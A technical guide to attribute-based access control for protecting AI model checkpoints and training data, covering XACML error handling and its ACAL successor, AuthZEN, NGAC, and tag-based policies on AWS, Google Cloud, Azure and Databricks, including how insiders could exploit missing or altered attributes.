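The Elm training job asks to read a level 4 Elm checkpoint from an attested server. It meets rule 1's other conditions, but its bag of clearances is empty. The "one-and-only" function then produces an error, and rule 1 returns Indeterminate{P}. Rule 2 returns Deny during an incident at Elm and NotApplicable otherwise. The PDP's answer depends on the combining algorithm:

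| Combining algorithm | No incident | Incident at Elm |
|---|---|---|
| Deny-overrides | Indeterminate | Deny |
| Permit-overrides | Indeterminate | Indeterminate |
| First-applicable | Indeterminate | Indeterminate |
| Deny-unless-permit | Deny | Deny |
| Permit-unless-deny | Permit | Deny |

When the answer is Indeterminate, the outcome depends on the PEP. A deny-biased PEP grants access only after a Permit, so it would stop the training job. A permit-biased PEP refuses access only after a Deny, so it would let the job read the weights. With permit-overrides or first-applicable, it would allow this even during the incident. The standard also describes a "base" PEP but leaves its behavior after Indeterminate or NotApplicable undefined, so in practice whoever programmed it makes the choice.

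OASIS is not entirely consistent on whether a PEP must deny access without an explicit Permit. Its security notes state that it must, but its requirements for PEPs allow the permit-biased kind. Another weakness of a permit-biased PEP is that it is required to enforce a Deny only if it can carry out the attached obligations. Read literally, this means that if a Deny comes with an obligation to email the security team and the mail server is down, the requester gets the file.

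A company guarding model weights should use deny-biased PEPs, but it still has to get the training job running, and the simplest way is to give the job a clearance. XACML can help diagnose missing attributes. A policy author can mark an attribute as MustBePresent, and if it is missing, the PDP can name it in its response. The PEP may then add the value and try again. The PDP can also withhold the name, because it would tell an attacker which attribute to forge.

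Alternatively, the developer could write a third rule that permits approved Elm training jobs to read Elm checkpoints from attested servers. With deny-overrides, the job would get access when there is no incident, because rule 1 could not have produced a Deny even without the error. With first-applicable, the PDP would stop at the error in rule 1 and never reach the new rule, unless the developer had put the new rule first.

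### When the missing attribute would have denied access

Missing attributes are more dangerous in rules that deny than in rules that permit. Suppose the incident database goes down during a break-in at Elm. The researcher with clearance 4 requests a checkpoint, and rule 1 returns Permit. If the author of rule 2 did not set MustBePresent and used "any-of" for the comparison, the PDP gets an empty bag, finds no match and evaluates rule 2 as NotApplicable. The policy then permits the download even though an incident is under way.

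With MustBePresent set to true, rule 2 returns Indeterminate{D} instead. Deny-overrides combines this with the Permit to give Indeterminate{DP}, and a deny-biased PEP refuses the request. For requests to be permitted when there is no incident, the security team has to record "incident = none" explicitly, because the PDP would treat an empty value as missing.

An attacker can also cause such gaps deliberately. *PTaCL* (2011), which presents a simpler policy language, calls this an attribute-hiding attack and warns that any ABAC system may be vulnerable. *Automated Certification of Authorisation Policy Resistance* (2013) gives the example of a document from an Austrian member that no other Austrian member may read. An Austrian who hides her nationality could open it. The paper cites a criterion for avoiding this: the system should grant an incomplete request only if it would grant the complete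 one. Rule 2 does not meet this criterion unless its author sets MustBePresent.

OASIS recommends avoiding rules that make exceptions in this way where possible, partly because groups change. Its example is a company where everyone in engineering except secretaries may edit source code. If the department merges with another that calls its secretaries administrative assistants, those assistants can edit the code too. But an incident rule is hard to do without, and MustBePresent seems an adequate safeguard for it.

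Deny-unless-permit would be a bad choice for the developer's policy, even though it turns every error into a Deny. It ignores rule 2 whenever rule 1 returns Permit, so the incident rule would have no effect. The developer therefore uses deny-overrides in an inner policy and deny-unless-permit in an outer policy set that contains only that policy. Denials then take priority, and the PDP returns only Permit or Deny. The PEP should still be deny-biased in case the PDP doesn't answer.

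### What a formal study found

XACML's treatment of errors has confused experts as well. Ramli, Nielson and Nielson (2011), in *The Logic of XACML*, translated the combining algorithms into mathematics and compared the results with two earlier attempts. They represent each result as a pair of numbers, the first for Deny and the second for Permit. A 1 means that the effect applies, ½ means that it might have applied without an error, and 0 means that it doesn't apply:

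- Deny = [1, 0]
- Permit = [0, 1]
- NotApplicable = [0, 0]
- Indeterminate{D} = [½, 0]
- Indeterminate{P} = [0, ½]
- Indeterminate{DP} = [½, ½]

To combine several results, one first takes the highest number in each position, which gives a pair [D, P]. For permit-overrides, the result is then:

- [0, 1] if P = 1
- [½, ½] if P = ½ and D ≥ ½
- [D, P] otherwise

During the incident at Elm, for example, the training job gets [0, ½] from rule 1 and [1, 0] from rule 2. The higher number in each position gives [1, ½], so permit-overrides returns [½, ½], or Indeterminate{DP}, as in the standard.

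One of the earlier attempts, by Bruns and colleagues, used Belnap logic, which has four values: true, false, neither and both. They treated Indeterminate as "both", a conflict between Permit and Deny. When permit-overrides combines a Permit with an Indeterminate, their formula gives Deny, but the standard requires Permit. A company that checked its policies with this formula might conclude that they denied access to a checkpoint when the real PDP would permit it.

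The other attempt, by Ni and colleagues, used D-algebra. When permit-overrides combines Indeterminate{P} with Deny, their formula gives a conflict between Permit and Deny, a result that doesn't exist in XACML. The correct result in version 3.0 is Indeterminate{DP}.

Ramli and colleagues also state that version 2.0 should give Indeterminate in this second case, where the Belnap formula gives Deny. This seems only partly right. Older versions had separate algorithms for combining rules and combining policies, and version 3.0 still lists both for compatibility. The rule-combining algorithm gives Indeterminate, but the policy-combining algorithm gives Deny, as the Belnap formula does. The criticism of the Belnap formula for combining Permit with Indeterminate holds either way.

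Companies also take a risk when they upgrade from the old algorithms. When the old version of deny-overrides combined policies, it turned any error into Deny, whereas the new version, which has the same name, can return Indeterminate. A company with permit-biased PEPs could therefore expose files by switching to the new version.

*Canonical Completeness in Lattice-Based Languages for Attribute-Based Access Control* (2017) criticizes the XACML standard for using Indeterminate both for unexpected errors and as a normal result of the only-one-applicable algorithm when more than one policy covers a request. The paper also finds no clear, uniform principle for how XACML's algorithms handle Indeterminate values.

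### From XACML 1.0 to ACAL

OASIS approved XACML 1.0 in February 2003, 2.0 in February 2005 and 3.0 in January 2013. Version 2.0 had only one kind of Indeterminate value, and *XACML 3.0 in Answer Set Programming* (2012) calls the new treatment of Indeterminate the main difference in version 3.0. In 2019, OASIS approved a standard way to write requests and responses in JSON, which many programmers find easier to work with than XML.

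The committee then began work on version 4.0, but by September 2025 it had renamed the project the Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL). On February 18, 2026, it published a draft of OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026). ACAL defines what policies mean independently of format, so implementers can write them in XML, JSON or YAML. OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 4.0* (2026) keeps the XACML name and defines the XML form. A separate draft, OASIS's *JSON Representation of ACAL Version 1.0 (JACAL)* (2026), defines the JSON form.

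ACAL mostly simplifies XACML. Policies can contain other policies, so ACAL has no policy sets. It uses one collection of combining algorithms for both rules and policies, and drops the old compatibility versions. It also drops the only-one-applicable algorithm, which removes one of the two uses of Indeterminate that critics found confusing. Rules no longer have targets, and a policy's target can be any true-or-false expression. Obligations and advice become two kinds of "notice". Policy authors can also define short names for attributes and functions, which otherwise have very long identifiers.

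The steps of deny-overrides, permit-overrides, first-applicable and deny-unless-permit stay the same, so the training job would get the same answers as before.

Two of the changes could cause security problems. In XACML 3.0, policy authors had to set MustBePresent each time they referred to an attribute. In ACAL they can omit it, and it defaults to false. This makes policies shorter, but an author who forgets the setting gets the more dangerous behavior for rules that deny.

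ACAL also reverses the argument order of several text functions. In XACML 3.0, "string-starts-with" checks whether its second argument begins with its first, whereas in ACAL it checks whether the first begins with the second. Suppose a company has a rule that denies access to any file whose name starts with "elm/", and converts it without swapping the arguments. ACAL will then check whether "elm/" starts with the file's full name, which is practically never true, so the rule would almost never deny access.

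ACAL still appears to be at the draft stage. A member of the OASIS committee moved to submit the drafts for 30 days of public review. A company that needs a finished standard should use XACML 3.0 for now, and could avoid the features that ACAL drops.

### Verbosity and adoption

People often complain that XACML is verbose. OASIS's first example policy lets anyone with an email address at a certain company do anything to any file, and it takes 39 lines in XACML 3.0. The same policy takes 25 lines in ACAL's XML form and 35 in its JSON form, so most of the improvement comes from the simpler structure and short names rather than from abandoning XML. Line counts are a crude measure, but all three versions are very long for a rule that fits in one sentence.

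The length of a policy matters for security because people have to review it. Ramli and colleagues replaced the XML with a compact notation before their analysis. *XACs-DyPol* (2020) describes XACML as the de facto standard for access control policies, but calls evaluating those policies challenging and error-prone.

It is harder to establish how widely companies use XACML. OASIS's committee page, *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) TC*, lists 18 implementations and related tools, but at least five are beta versions and another has a scheduled start date of September 2009. OASIS's *Minutes for 15 January 2026 TC meeting* (2026) show that the committee had only three voting members a month before it published ACAL. However, a small committee could maintain a language with many users, and the International Telecommunication Union has adopted XACML 3.0 as an international standard,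 according to OASIS's *Project news*. The evidence suggests few people are still developing XACML, but it doesn't show how many organizations run it.

Newer systems often use policy languages other than XACML's but keep its division between PEP and PDP. But these components have lacked a common language. Curity, which sells identity software, explains in *OpenID Authorization Exchange (AuthZEN)* that a PEP built for the policy engine Open Policy Agent can't use a XACML PDP, and a XACML PEP can't use Open Policy Agent. A company that wants to change its PDP may therefore have to rewrite every PEP.

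AuthZEN, an OpenID Foundation project, standardizes only the messages between the policy enforcement point (PEP) and the policy decision point (PDP). Its Authorization API 1.0 became a final specification in January 2026, according to the OpenID Foundation's *Authorization API 1.0 Final Specification Approved* (2026). The PEP sends a JSON message that describes the subject, the resource, the action and the circumstances. As Nordic APIs' *AuthZEN* explains, the PDP answers with allow or deny and may add further information, such as a demand for stronger authentication. The specification does not cover how the PDP reaches its decision.

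Axiomatics, which sells authorization software, says that AuthZEN maps directly to XACML's own JSON interface. That seems right for requests, but XACML has four possible answers and AuthZEN has only two. The PDP's side therefore has to convert Indeterminate and NotApplicable to allow or deny before the answer reaches the PEP. If that conversion turns errors into "allow", a deny-biased PEP can't correct them, so the example developer would want its outer layer of deny-unless-permit here too.

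### Next Generation Access Control

Next Generation Access Control (NGAC), the rival standard that NIST compared with XACML, avoids such Indeterminate results because it doesn't evaluate formulas. An administrator links groups of users to groups of files and specifies what each link permits, and the PDP looks for a path from the user to the file. The example developer could keep one set of links for projects and another for sensitivity levels, and require a path in both. The training job with no clearance would have no path in the second set, so NGAC would refuse it without the developer having to choose a combining algorithm. Listing everything that one person can reach is also easier, because the PDP can follow the links outward from that person. However, NGAC lacks environment conditions, so the developer would need separate software to add and remove links as laptops pass or fail attestation.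 XACML is therefore better for rules that depend on current circumstances, and NGAC is better for stable rules that the company wants to review often.

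## Tag-based access policies on Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds

Companies that rent cloud storage don't usually install XACML, because the provider already runs its own policy decision point. Amazon, Google and Microsoft each have a policy language that can test tags, which are key-value pairs such as "project = Elm". None of these languages can express the example developer's rule exactly as written, mainly because none can directly check whether a clearance tag is at least as high as a level tag.

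### Comparing the requester's tag with the file's tag

On Amazon Web Services (AWS), the policy engine is called Identity and Access Management (IAM). When someone asks to read a file, IAM collects the facts of the request, including the tags on the requester (the "principal", in Amazon's terms) and the tags on the storage. An ordinary condition compares one of these facts with a fixed value. To compare two tags with each other, the author puts a variable where the fixed value would go:

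`"s3:BucketTag/project": "${aws:PrincipalTag/project}"`

The left side is the project tag on the storage. The right side is a placeholder, which IAM replaces with the requester's project tag before comparing the two. If an Elm researcher sends the request, the right side becomes "Elm", and the condition is true only if the storage is also tagged "Elm". The usual text comparison is case-sensitive, so "Elm" and "elm" don't match.

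As with the example developer's own rule, a fourth project needs only new tags, not a new policy. But according to AWS's *IAM policy elements*, variables work in comparisons of text and Amazon's resource names, not numbers or dates, and they can stand only for facts with a single value.

### How facts about staff become session tags

The example developer keeps its project lists and clearances in its own systems, so it needs a way to send them to the cloud. AWS does this with session tags, which belong to one login rather than to a permanent account:

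1. The researcher logs in to the company's identity provider, such as Microsoft Entra ID.
2. The identity provider looks up her attributes and writes them into a signed message, using one of two common login standards, SAML or OpenID Connect.
3. AWS checks the message and gives her temporary credentials for a role, with her attributes attached as tags.
4. IAM includes those tags in the facts for every request she makes with the credentials.

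The role must explicitly allow the identity provider to pass tags, or the login fails. It can also require particular tags. In AWS's *IAM tutorial*, people can use a role only if their login includes tags for cost center, project and team, and the team is engineering or quality assurance. The example developer could require a project and a clearance in the same way.

A training job can get access the same way if the company's identity service issues OpenID Connect tokens to programs. The job's token would then carry "project = Elm" and "purpose = pretraining", and the same policies could cover both people and jobs. Amazon's activity log, CloudTrail, records the session's tags, so an investigator can later see which attributes a requester had.

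AWS allows at most 50 such tags per session, each with a single value of up to 256 characters. The single-value limit is awkward for a researcher who works on both Birch and Elm. The simplest solution is for her to choose one project when she logs in. Session tags are also fixed when the session starts. If she leaves Elm at noon, her existing credentials keep the Elm tag until they expire, so the company should keep sessions short.

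### Bucket, access point and object tags

Amazon's main storage service, S3, keeps files ("objects") in containers called buckets. S3 policies have long been able to check tags on individual objects, but Amazon extended tag-based control to buckets only in 2025. It began in July with directory buckets, a high-performance kind (AWS, *Amazon S3 Express One Zone now supports tags for cost allocation*, 2025). In August it added access points, which are named entrances to a bucket with their own policies (AWS, *Amazon S3 Access Points now support tags for Attribute-Based Access Control*, 2025). Ordinary buckets, called general purpose buckets, followed on November 21 (AWS, *Amazon S3 now supports attribute-based access control*, 2025).

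These tags control different things:

| Tag on | Name in a policy | On by default? | What a policy can control with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bucket | s3:BucketTag | No, for general purpose buckets | Reading, writing and listing everything in the bucket |
| Access point | s3:AccessPointTag | Yes | Requests that come through that entrance |
| Object | s3:ExistingObjectTag | Yes | Reading that file, but not overwriting or deleting it |

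Bucket tags suit facts that all files in a bucket share, such as the project. Object tags suit sensitivity levels, because an early checkpoint and a final one may sit in the same bucket. But a large checkpoint usually consists of many files, and each needs its own tags. An object can have at most ten tags, according to CS Browser's *Amazon S3 Object Tagging*, a page from the maker of an S3 file manager. The example developer could use seven for the project, the secrecy and integrity levels, a mark for personal data, the approved uses, a license expiry date and the export status.

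AWS's *Tagging and access control policies* explains that a policy can't allow or refuse an overwrite or deletion based on the file's existing tags. A developer therefore can't rely on an "integrity = 4" tag on a checkpoint to stop a saboteur from replacing it. The developer should instead put files that need the same protection from tampering in the same bucket and tag the bucket.

Access point tags are useful when several teams share one dataset. The company can create an access point for each team, for example one that only allows reading, and tag it with the team's project.

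Amazon also has a more general name, aws:ResourceTag, but its manuals are inconsistent about what it covers when a request comes through an access point. AWS's *Using tags with S3 general purpose buckets* says it refers to the bucket's tags. One part of *Using tags with S3 Access Points for general purpose buckets* says it covers only the access point's tags, and another part says the access point and the bucket must both have the tag. A company guarding weights should use the specific names instead, and test them.

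### Turning on tag control for a bucket

The company has to enable tag-based access control separately for each general purpose S3 bucket. Until it does, bucket tags have no effect on access. Staff will quickly notice if a policy meant to grant access to buckets tagged "Elm" doesn't work, but they may not notice if a policy meant to deny access to buckets with a certain tag isn't blocking anyone.

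Enabling ABAC on a bucket can also change who has access to it. Many companies first tagged their buckets to divide up the bill, and an old policy that mentions one of those tags may now take effect for the first time. AWS's *Enabling ABAC in general purpose buckets* recommends auditing existing policies first. The company also has to update its tagging scripts, because the older commands for adding and removing bucket tags stop working once ABAC is enabled.

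The permission to turn tag control on also allows someone to turn it off, so it should belong to the security team.

### A policy for reading checkpoints

Suppose the example developer has one bucket of checkpoints for each project, with a project tag on each bucket and tag control enabled. It attaches this policy to the one role that all its researchers use:

```
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
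    "Effect": "Allow",
    "Action": "s3:GetObject",
    "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::example-checkpoints-*/*",
    "Condition": {
      "StringEquals": {
        "s3:BucketTag/project": "${aws:PrincipalTag/project}"
      }
    }
  }]
}
```

Line by line:

- **Version** chooses the edition of the policy language, not of this policy. The date has to be there because older editions don't support variables and would read the placeholder as ordinary text.
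- **Statement** begins the list of rules. This policy has only one.
- **Effect** makes the rule grant access. IAM refuses any request that no rule allows.
- **Action** limits the rule to reading files. Researchers can't use it to list, change or delete them.
- **Resource** covers every file in every bucket whose name starts with "example-checkpoints-". The first asterisk stands for the rest of the bucket's name and the second for the file's name.
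- **Condition** introduces the tests that the request must pass.
- **StringEquals** requires an exact text match.
- **The last test** compares the bucket's project tag with the researcher's.

An Elm researcher can therefore read the files in the Elm bucket, and a Birch researcher can't.

The policy only adds permissions. If the Elm researcher also has a broad administrator policy, she can read Birch's checkpoints too, because one matching permission is enough. To prevent this, the company can write a second statement with the effect "Deny" that applies when the tags differ. In IAM, a denial overrides any number of permissions, much like deny-overrides in XACML. The company would then have to exempt the few people and jobs that need access to several projects.

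Copying Amazon's examples to write that statement is risky. One sample policy in its guide to bucket tags denies listing, reading and writing when the project tags match. The policy works as described, but it would lock the Elm team out of Elm's bucket without blocking anyone else.

### Clearances and levels on AWS

The rule also compares the requester's clearance with the checkpoint's level. IAM has a "greater than or equal to" operator, but AWS's *IAM JSON policy elements* lists variables as unsupported for all numeric operators. A policy can therefore compare a numeric tag with a fixed value such as 3, but not with another tag.

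The easiest solution is one statement for each level, with a list of the clearances that are high enough. For level 3, the condition would be:

```
"StringEquals": {
  "s3:BucketTag/project": "${aws:PrincipalTag/project}",
  "s3:ExistingObjectTag/level": "3",
  "aws:PrincipalTag/clearance": ["3", "4"],
  "aws:PrincipalTag/attested": "yes"
}
```

IAM requires all four lines to match, and treats the values inside the square brackets as alternatives. The statement for level 4 would accept only clearance 4. The statements for levels 1 and 2 would accept more clearances and leave out the last line, since the developer's rule requires an attested device only for levels 3 and 4. The rule takes four statements, however many projects the company has. These statements must replace the simpler policy, which would otherwise keep granting access to every level.

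A company with many levels could instead write the order into the tag itself. A researcher with clearance 3 would get the tag "levels = :1:2:3:", and a single condition would look for the file's level in that text:

`"StringLike": {"aws:PrincipalTag/levels": "*:${s3:ExistingObjectTag/level}:*"}`

The asterisks match any text, so the condition is true if ":3:" appears anywhere in her tag. Amazon's rules for variables allow this, and the same method works for someone on two projects, with a tag such as ":Birch:Elm:". Without the colons, "Elm" would also match a project called "Elmwood". But with only four levels, I expect most reviewers would find the separate statements easier to check.

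The device condition is the weakest part. The identity provider can check the researcher's laptop when she logs in and send the result as the "attested" tag, but IAM then uses that result for the rest of the session, even if malware infects the laptop ten minutes later.

### Machine-learning resources and agents on AWS

SageMaker, Amazon's machine-learning service, also supports tag conditions that control who may view, change or delete its entries for training jobs, models and the groups of model versions in its registry. The weights are normally stored in S3, so a researcher who can't open a model's registry entry may still be able to download its weights unless the bucket has an equivalent policy. A training job reads its data with the permissions of the role it runs under, which may be broader than those of the person who started it.

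Amazon also extended tag control to structured data. AWS's *Amazon S3 now supports tags on S3 Tables* (2025) describes tags for individual tables and the special buckets that hold them. This suits training data stored as rows with columns for source, license and text.

Amazon previewed a new kind of identity for AI agents on December 1, 2026. According to KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight*, each agent and sub-agent will get its own credentials, with no more access than the person it works for. This is the limit the example developer wants, but Amazon had not yet explained how the new identities will work with existing roles and policies, and it would be premature to design around them before it does.

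### Google Cloud

Google Cloud has both "tags" and "labels", but its labels can't control access. Companies use them to sort resources and divide up the bill. A company that wants to enforce sensitivity labels on Google Cloud has to store them as tags.

Google manages its tags more strictly than Amazon does. An administrator must define each tag and its permitted values before anyone can attach it, which prevents misspellings. Google Cloud's *Creating and managing tags* lists a limit of 1,000 tags for each organization or cloud project (Google's name for a container of resources), with up to 1,000 values per tag. Each resource can have up to 50 tags, with only one value for each, according to Google Cloud's *Manage tags for resources*, a guide for virtual machines.

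The clouds differ most in how they handle tag inheritance. Google arranges resources in a tree, with the organization at the top, then folders, cloud projects and individual resources. A tag on a folder applies to everything below it unless someone attaches a different value lower down. The example developer could tag one folder "project = Elm", and every new bucket inside it would inherit that tag. It could also set "level = 4" for the whole organization and override this for less sensitive material. Google Cloud's *Tags overview* recommends a safe default of this kind.

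Inheritance also makes it easy to block access to a project during a suspected break-in. The security team adds the tag "incident = yes" to Elm's folder, and a rule written in advance blocks access to everything in it. On AWS, the team would have to tag each Elm bucket separately or change a policy. But Google's tag changes usually take up to two minutes to take effect and can take seven. A thief with a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could copy a 310 GiB model in about four and a half minutes, before a slow change takes effect.

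#### Conditions on roles

Google grants access by giving a role, such as "may read stored files", to a person or group. An IAM Condition limits the role to certain circumstances:

`resource.matchTag('123456789012/project', 'elm')`

The number identifies the organization. With this condition, the role applies only to resources that have or inherit the Elm tag.

The value 'elm' is fixed, and Google has no equivalent of Amazon's variable for the requester's project. Google Cloud's *Attribute reference for IAM Conditions* lists only two attributes of the requester, the account's type and its identity. Both work only in a separate kind of policy that sets the outer limits of what someone can access. The company therefore has to sort people into groups that represent facts about them or, if staff log in through an outside identity provider, grant roles to everyone whose login has a certain attribute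 value.

This brings back some of the role explosion. With a group for each combination of project and clearance, the example developer would need 3 × 4 = 12 groups, each with its own conditional role. Deny rules offer a better way, since they can also test tags:

- Three roles, one for each project, let its members read resources with that project's tag.
- Three deny rules, for levels 2, 3 and 4, refuse everyone except the people whose clearance is high enough.

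Someone on Elm with clearance 2 passes the first test for a level 3 Elm checkpoint, but the deny rule for level 3 then blocks her. This approach takes six rules rather than 12, or 13 rather than 40 with ten projects. Level 1 needs no deny rule because all staff have at least clearance 1.

If someone deletes a tag and later creates another with the same name but a different meaning, conditions written for the old tag will apply to the new one. Google Cloud's *Tags and conditional access* suggests referring to tags by their permanent ID numbers, which Google never reuses. This makes the conditions harder to read, but that is an acceptable drawback for model weights.

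#### Device checks

Google can check devices through access levels, which an administrator defines using facts such as the network address, the time and the state of the laptop. An access level can require that the company owns the device or that an administrator has approved it, according to Chef, which makes software for checking cloud settings. These requirements are weaker than hardware attestation, but the example developer could approve only laptops that pass its own attestation check.

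The developer can't just add an access level as a condition on the role for reading checkpoints, because among Google's services, only Identity-Aware Proxy, a gateway that checks people before they reach a web application, supports access levels in role conditions. Google Cloud's *Setting up context-aware access with Identity-Aware Proxy* gives an example of a condition that admits a group to a web address only if the request meets a named access level. The developer could put a download page for checkpoints behind this gateway, but would also have to block direct requests to the storage.

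Another Google product, VPC Service Controls, can require an access level for requests from outside a protected perimeter, including requests to storage. The perimeter surrounds whole cloud projects rather than single files, so to check devices only for checkpoints at levels 3 and 4, the developer would have to keep those checkpoints in separate projects.

#### Storage and machine-learning resources

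Google Cloud's *Services that support tags* lists Cloud Storage, the BigQuery database and Artifact Registry, which stores software packages. In Cloud Storage, the tags go on buckets, so the developer would need a separate bucket for each level. A condition can instead check whether a file's name starts with a prefix such as "elm/level4/". This works for individual files, but the file's name becomes its label, so moving the file to another folder changes who can read it.

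Google's machine-learning service, Vertex AI, has less support. Only its notebook product, Vertex AI Workbench, is on the list. Access to models in the registry, training jobs and managed datasets can be controlled only through the tags of the cloud project that contains them. Google Cloud also doesn't list Vertex AI among the services that recognize conditions on names and types, although it does list models stored in BigQuery. A developer that uses Vertex AI should therefore create a separate cloud project for each combination of project and level that needs different access.

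### Microsoft Azure

Azure also has more than one kind of tag. Its ordinary resource tags are mostly for organization and billing. Each resource can have up to 50, and resources don't inherit them from the groups or subscriptions that contain them, according to Broadcom's *Tag limitations with public cloud providers*. Access rules for stored files, which Azure calls blobs, use blob index tags instead. Each blob can have up to ten index tags, which are always text.

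A company records facts about people in custom security attributes, which it defines in Microsoft Entra ID and assigns to staff and applications. Since Entra ID is also the login system for Azure, the company doesn't need to pass these facts as session tags. An attribute can have several values, so a researcher on two projects has "projects = Birch, Elm". A company can have up to 500 active attributes and assign up to 50 values to each person, which should be plenty for a scheme like the example developer's.

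A role assignment condition brings the two together. The company gives its researchers the role for reading blobs, and the condition limits which blobs they can read. With the long attribute names shortened, the developer's first two conditions look like this:

```
@Resource[tags:project]
    ForAnyOfAnyValues:StringEquals @Principal[projects]
AND
@Resource[tags:level]
    ForAnyOfAnyValues:StringEquals @Principal[readablelevels]
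```

The first half is true if the file's project is one of the researcher's projects, as the rule requires. The second half checks whether the file's level is on a list the company gives the researcher, such as "1, 2, 3" for clearance 3. The list is needed because Azure can compare numbers, but a blob's level is text. One condition covers every project and level. Of the three clouds, Azure comes closest to the original formula here.

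The condition can't test the state of a laptop, but it can test the time and network path of a request. The developer could therefore require requests for levels 3 and 4 to come through a private connection that only attested machines can use. Microsoft's separate login rules, called Conditional Access, can require a healthy company laptop, but they apply when someone signs in to a service, not when they open a particular blob.

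Azure also gives customers no general way to write a deny rule that overrides other permissions. A condition limits only the role it belongs to. If a researcher also holds the same role without a condition, perhaps through a group she joined years ago, she can read every checkpoint. The company therefore has to search for unconditional roles before it can rely on the conditional ones. It should also disable the storage account's master keys, because requests made with them bypass role conditions.

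Role assignment conditions on data mainly cover blobs and message queues. In Azure Machine Learning, ordinary roles control access to registered models, training jobs and datasets, usually for a whole workspace at once, so a developer would need separate workspaces for Alder, Birch and Elm. The developer would also need to check that storage for very large datasets supports blob index tags, because Azure has traditionally not offered them in accounts that arrange files in true folders, which many data-processing tools prefer.

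### Governed tags on training tables

Training data is often stored in tables, where one column may be much more sensitive than the rest. A file of customer complaints might have harmless text in one column and email addresses in another, and a policy based on a tag for the whole file can't restrict access to the addresses alone.

Databricks, a data platform that runs on all three clouds, uses governed tags, whose names and permitted values the customer defines centrally. According to Microsoft's *Governed tags*, an account can have up to 1,000 such tags, with up to 500 values each. Databricks can also scan tables and tag columns automatically, with tags such as class.email_address, class.us_ssn and class.credit_card. Automatic tagging works for email addresses because software can recognize them, but it doesn't work for model checkpoints.

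An access policy can then refer to the tags instead of particular tables. The example developer might write one policy that hides every column tagged as an email address from everyone except its privacy team. If someone adds a new table, the policy applies as soon as the scan has tagged its email column. Another policy could hide rows, such as text from a publisher whose license has expired.

Databricks also has a tag for marking a table as certified or deprecated. The developer could create a similar tag, such as "approved use = pretraining", to record which tables a training job may read.

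These policies identify people by group, so, like Google's, they don't directly compare a researcher's clearance with a table's level. They also apply only to requests that go through Databricks. The tables are stored as files in a cloud bucket, and someone with direct access to the bucket could read the hidden columns. The company therefore also needs a strict policy on the bucket, ideally one that admits only Databricks.

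### How far each cloud can express the rule

The table covers the developer's rule for reading checkpoints, along with its rule that closes a project during an incident.

| Part of the rule | Amazon | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project matches | Yes, with one comparison for all projects; people on several projects choose one or need a packed tag | Partly, with one role for each project | Yes, with one comparison, including for people on several projects |
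| Clearance at least as high as level | Partly, with one statement for each level or a text search | Partly, with one deny rule for each level above 1 | Partly, with a list of readable levels for each person |
| Attested device for levels 3 and 4 | Partly, with a session tag that records a check at login | Partly, with a perimeter around separate cloud projects | Partly, by testing the network path |
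| Different levels for files in one container | Yes, for reading | Only through file names | Yes, where blob index tags are available |
| Refuse everything during an incident | Yes, with a deny statement and a tag on each bucket | Yes, with a deny rule and one inherited tag, after a delay of up to seven minutes | No overriding rule; the company has to change or remove roles |

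## Keeping labels and attributes correct

The cloud policies in the previous section all depend on tags, but none of them checks whether a tag is correct. Under ABAC, anyone who can edit an attribute can change who has access. Suppose an Elm member with clearance 2 can edit the tags on Elm's files. She can relabel a level 4 checkpoint as level 2 and then download it, without any fault in the policy engine.

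With an access list, a company mainly has to trust the file's owner. The 2014 guide by Hu and colleagues shows that ABAC spreads this trust among everyone who writes policies or supplies attributes. Each attribute has an authority, such as the security team for clearances. A wrong value leads to the wrong access whether it comes from complacency, error, delay or malice (Hu, Ferraiolo and Kuhn, 2019, *Attribute Considerations for Access Control Systems*), but these causes need quite different remedies.

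### Altered values

People should not be able to change attributes that affect their own access. Under the 2014 guide, they may not change their own clearance, or change a file's attributes to get a different access decision. The second rule is harder to comply with because the people who create files usually also set the files' attributes.

The best protection is to separate the right to tag from the right to read. According to AWS, Amazon S3 has separate permissions for reading files, adding bucket tags and removing bucket tags. Tags on individual files have their own permissions. The example developer has to restrict all of these because it records projects in bucket tags and sensitivity levels in file tags. Removing a tag can be as harmful as changing it, since some policies grant access when a tag is missing.

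The developer gives the tagging permissions to one small labeling program, which writes the tags for new files and makes approved changes to the tags on existing files. Anyone who can edit the program can still change every label, so two people must approve changes to its code.

Many staff also need to tag storage for ordinary reasons, such as dividing up the bill. A company can let them edit some tags and not others, but the wording of the policy needs care:

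- A rule that allows tagging should require every tag name in the request to be on the permitted list.
- A rule that forbids tagging should apply if even one name is on the restricted list.

AWS's samples don't always follow this pattern. One in *Multivalued context key examples* blocks a request only if all the tag names in it are restricted. If a developer copied it to protect "level", someone could get around it by adding a harmless tag, such as "color", to the request. Another sample, from AWS's guide to condition operators, allows tagging as long as one of the tag names is "environment", so the request can include other tags too.

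A policy can also limit a tag's values, for example to the numbers 1 to 4. This prevents misspellings, but it doesn't stop someone from choosing a permitted value that is too low.

AWS recommends auditing policies before turning on tag-based control for a bucket. That audit should also cover who can change the bucket's tags. The accountants who maintain a billing tag may not know that it now controls who can read the weights. Since the company has to grant new tagging permissions after the switch, it can give them to fewer people.

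Finally, the company should log every change to an attribute, along with who approved it, and the people who can change attributes should not be able to edit the log. A thief could lower a checkpoint's level, copy the file and restore the level ten minutes later. The label would look correct in any later review, and only the log would show the change. An alert when someone downloads a file soon after its level drops would catch the simplest version of this attack.

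### Missing values

On AWS, a condition about a missing tag still evaluates to true or false, depending on how the condition is written. The table combines AWS's rules with those in its *Single-valued vs. multivalued context keys*, and assumes all other conditions in the statement are true.

| Condition | Result if the value is missing | In a statement that allows access | In a statement that denies access |
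|---|---|---|---|
| StringEquals | False | Doesn't grant access | Doesn't block access |
| StringNotEquals | True | Grants access | Blocks access |
| StringEqualsIfExists | True | Grants access | Blocks access |
| ForAllValues:StringEquals | True | Grants access | Blocks access |
| ForAnyValue:StringEquals | False | Doesn't grant access | Doesn't block access |

For model weights, a missing value should never help the requester gain access. Conditions in allow statements should therefore evaluate to false when a value is missing, and conditions in deny statements should evaluate to true.

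The developer's policies for reading checkpoints pass this test because they use StringEquals to allow access. An untagged checkpoint matches none of the four statements, so nobody can read it through them. But suppose the developer also tries to keep contractors away from level 4 files by denying them access when "level" equals "4". If someone forgets to tag a level 4 file, this statement doesn't block it. It is safer to deny contractors access when the level is not 1, 2 or 3, because that also covers files with no level.

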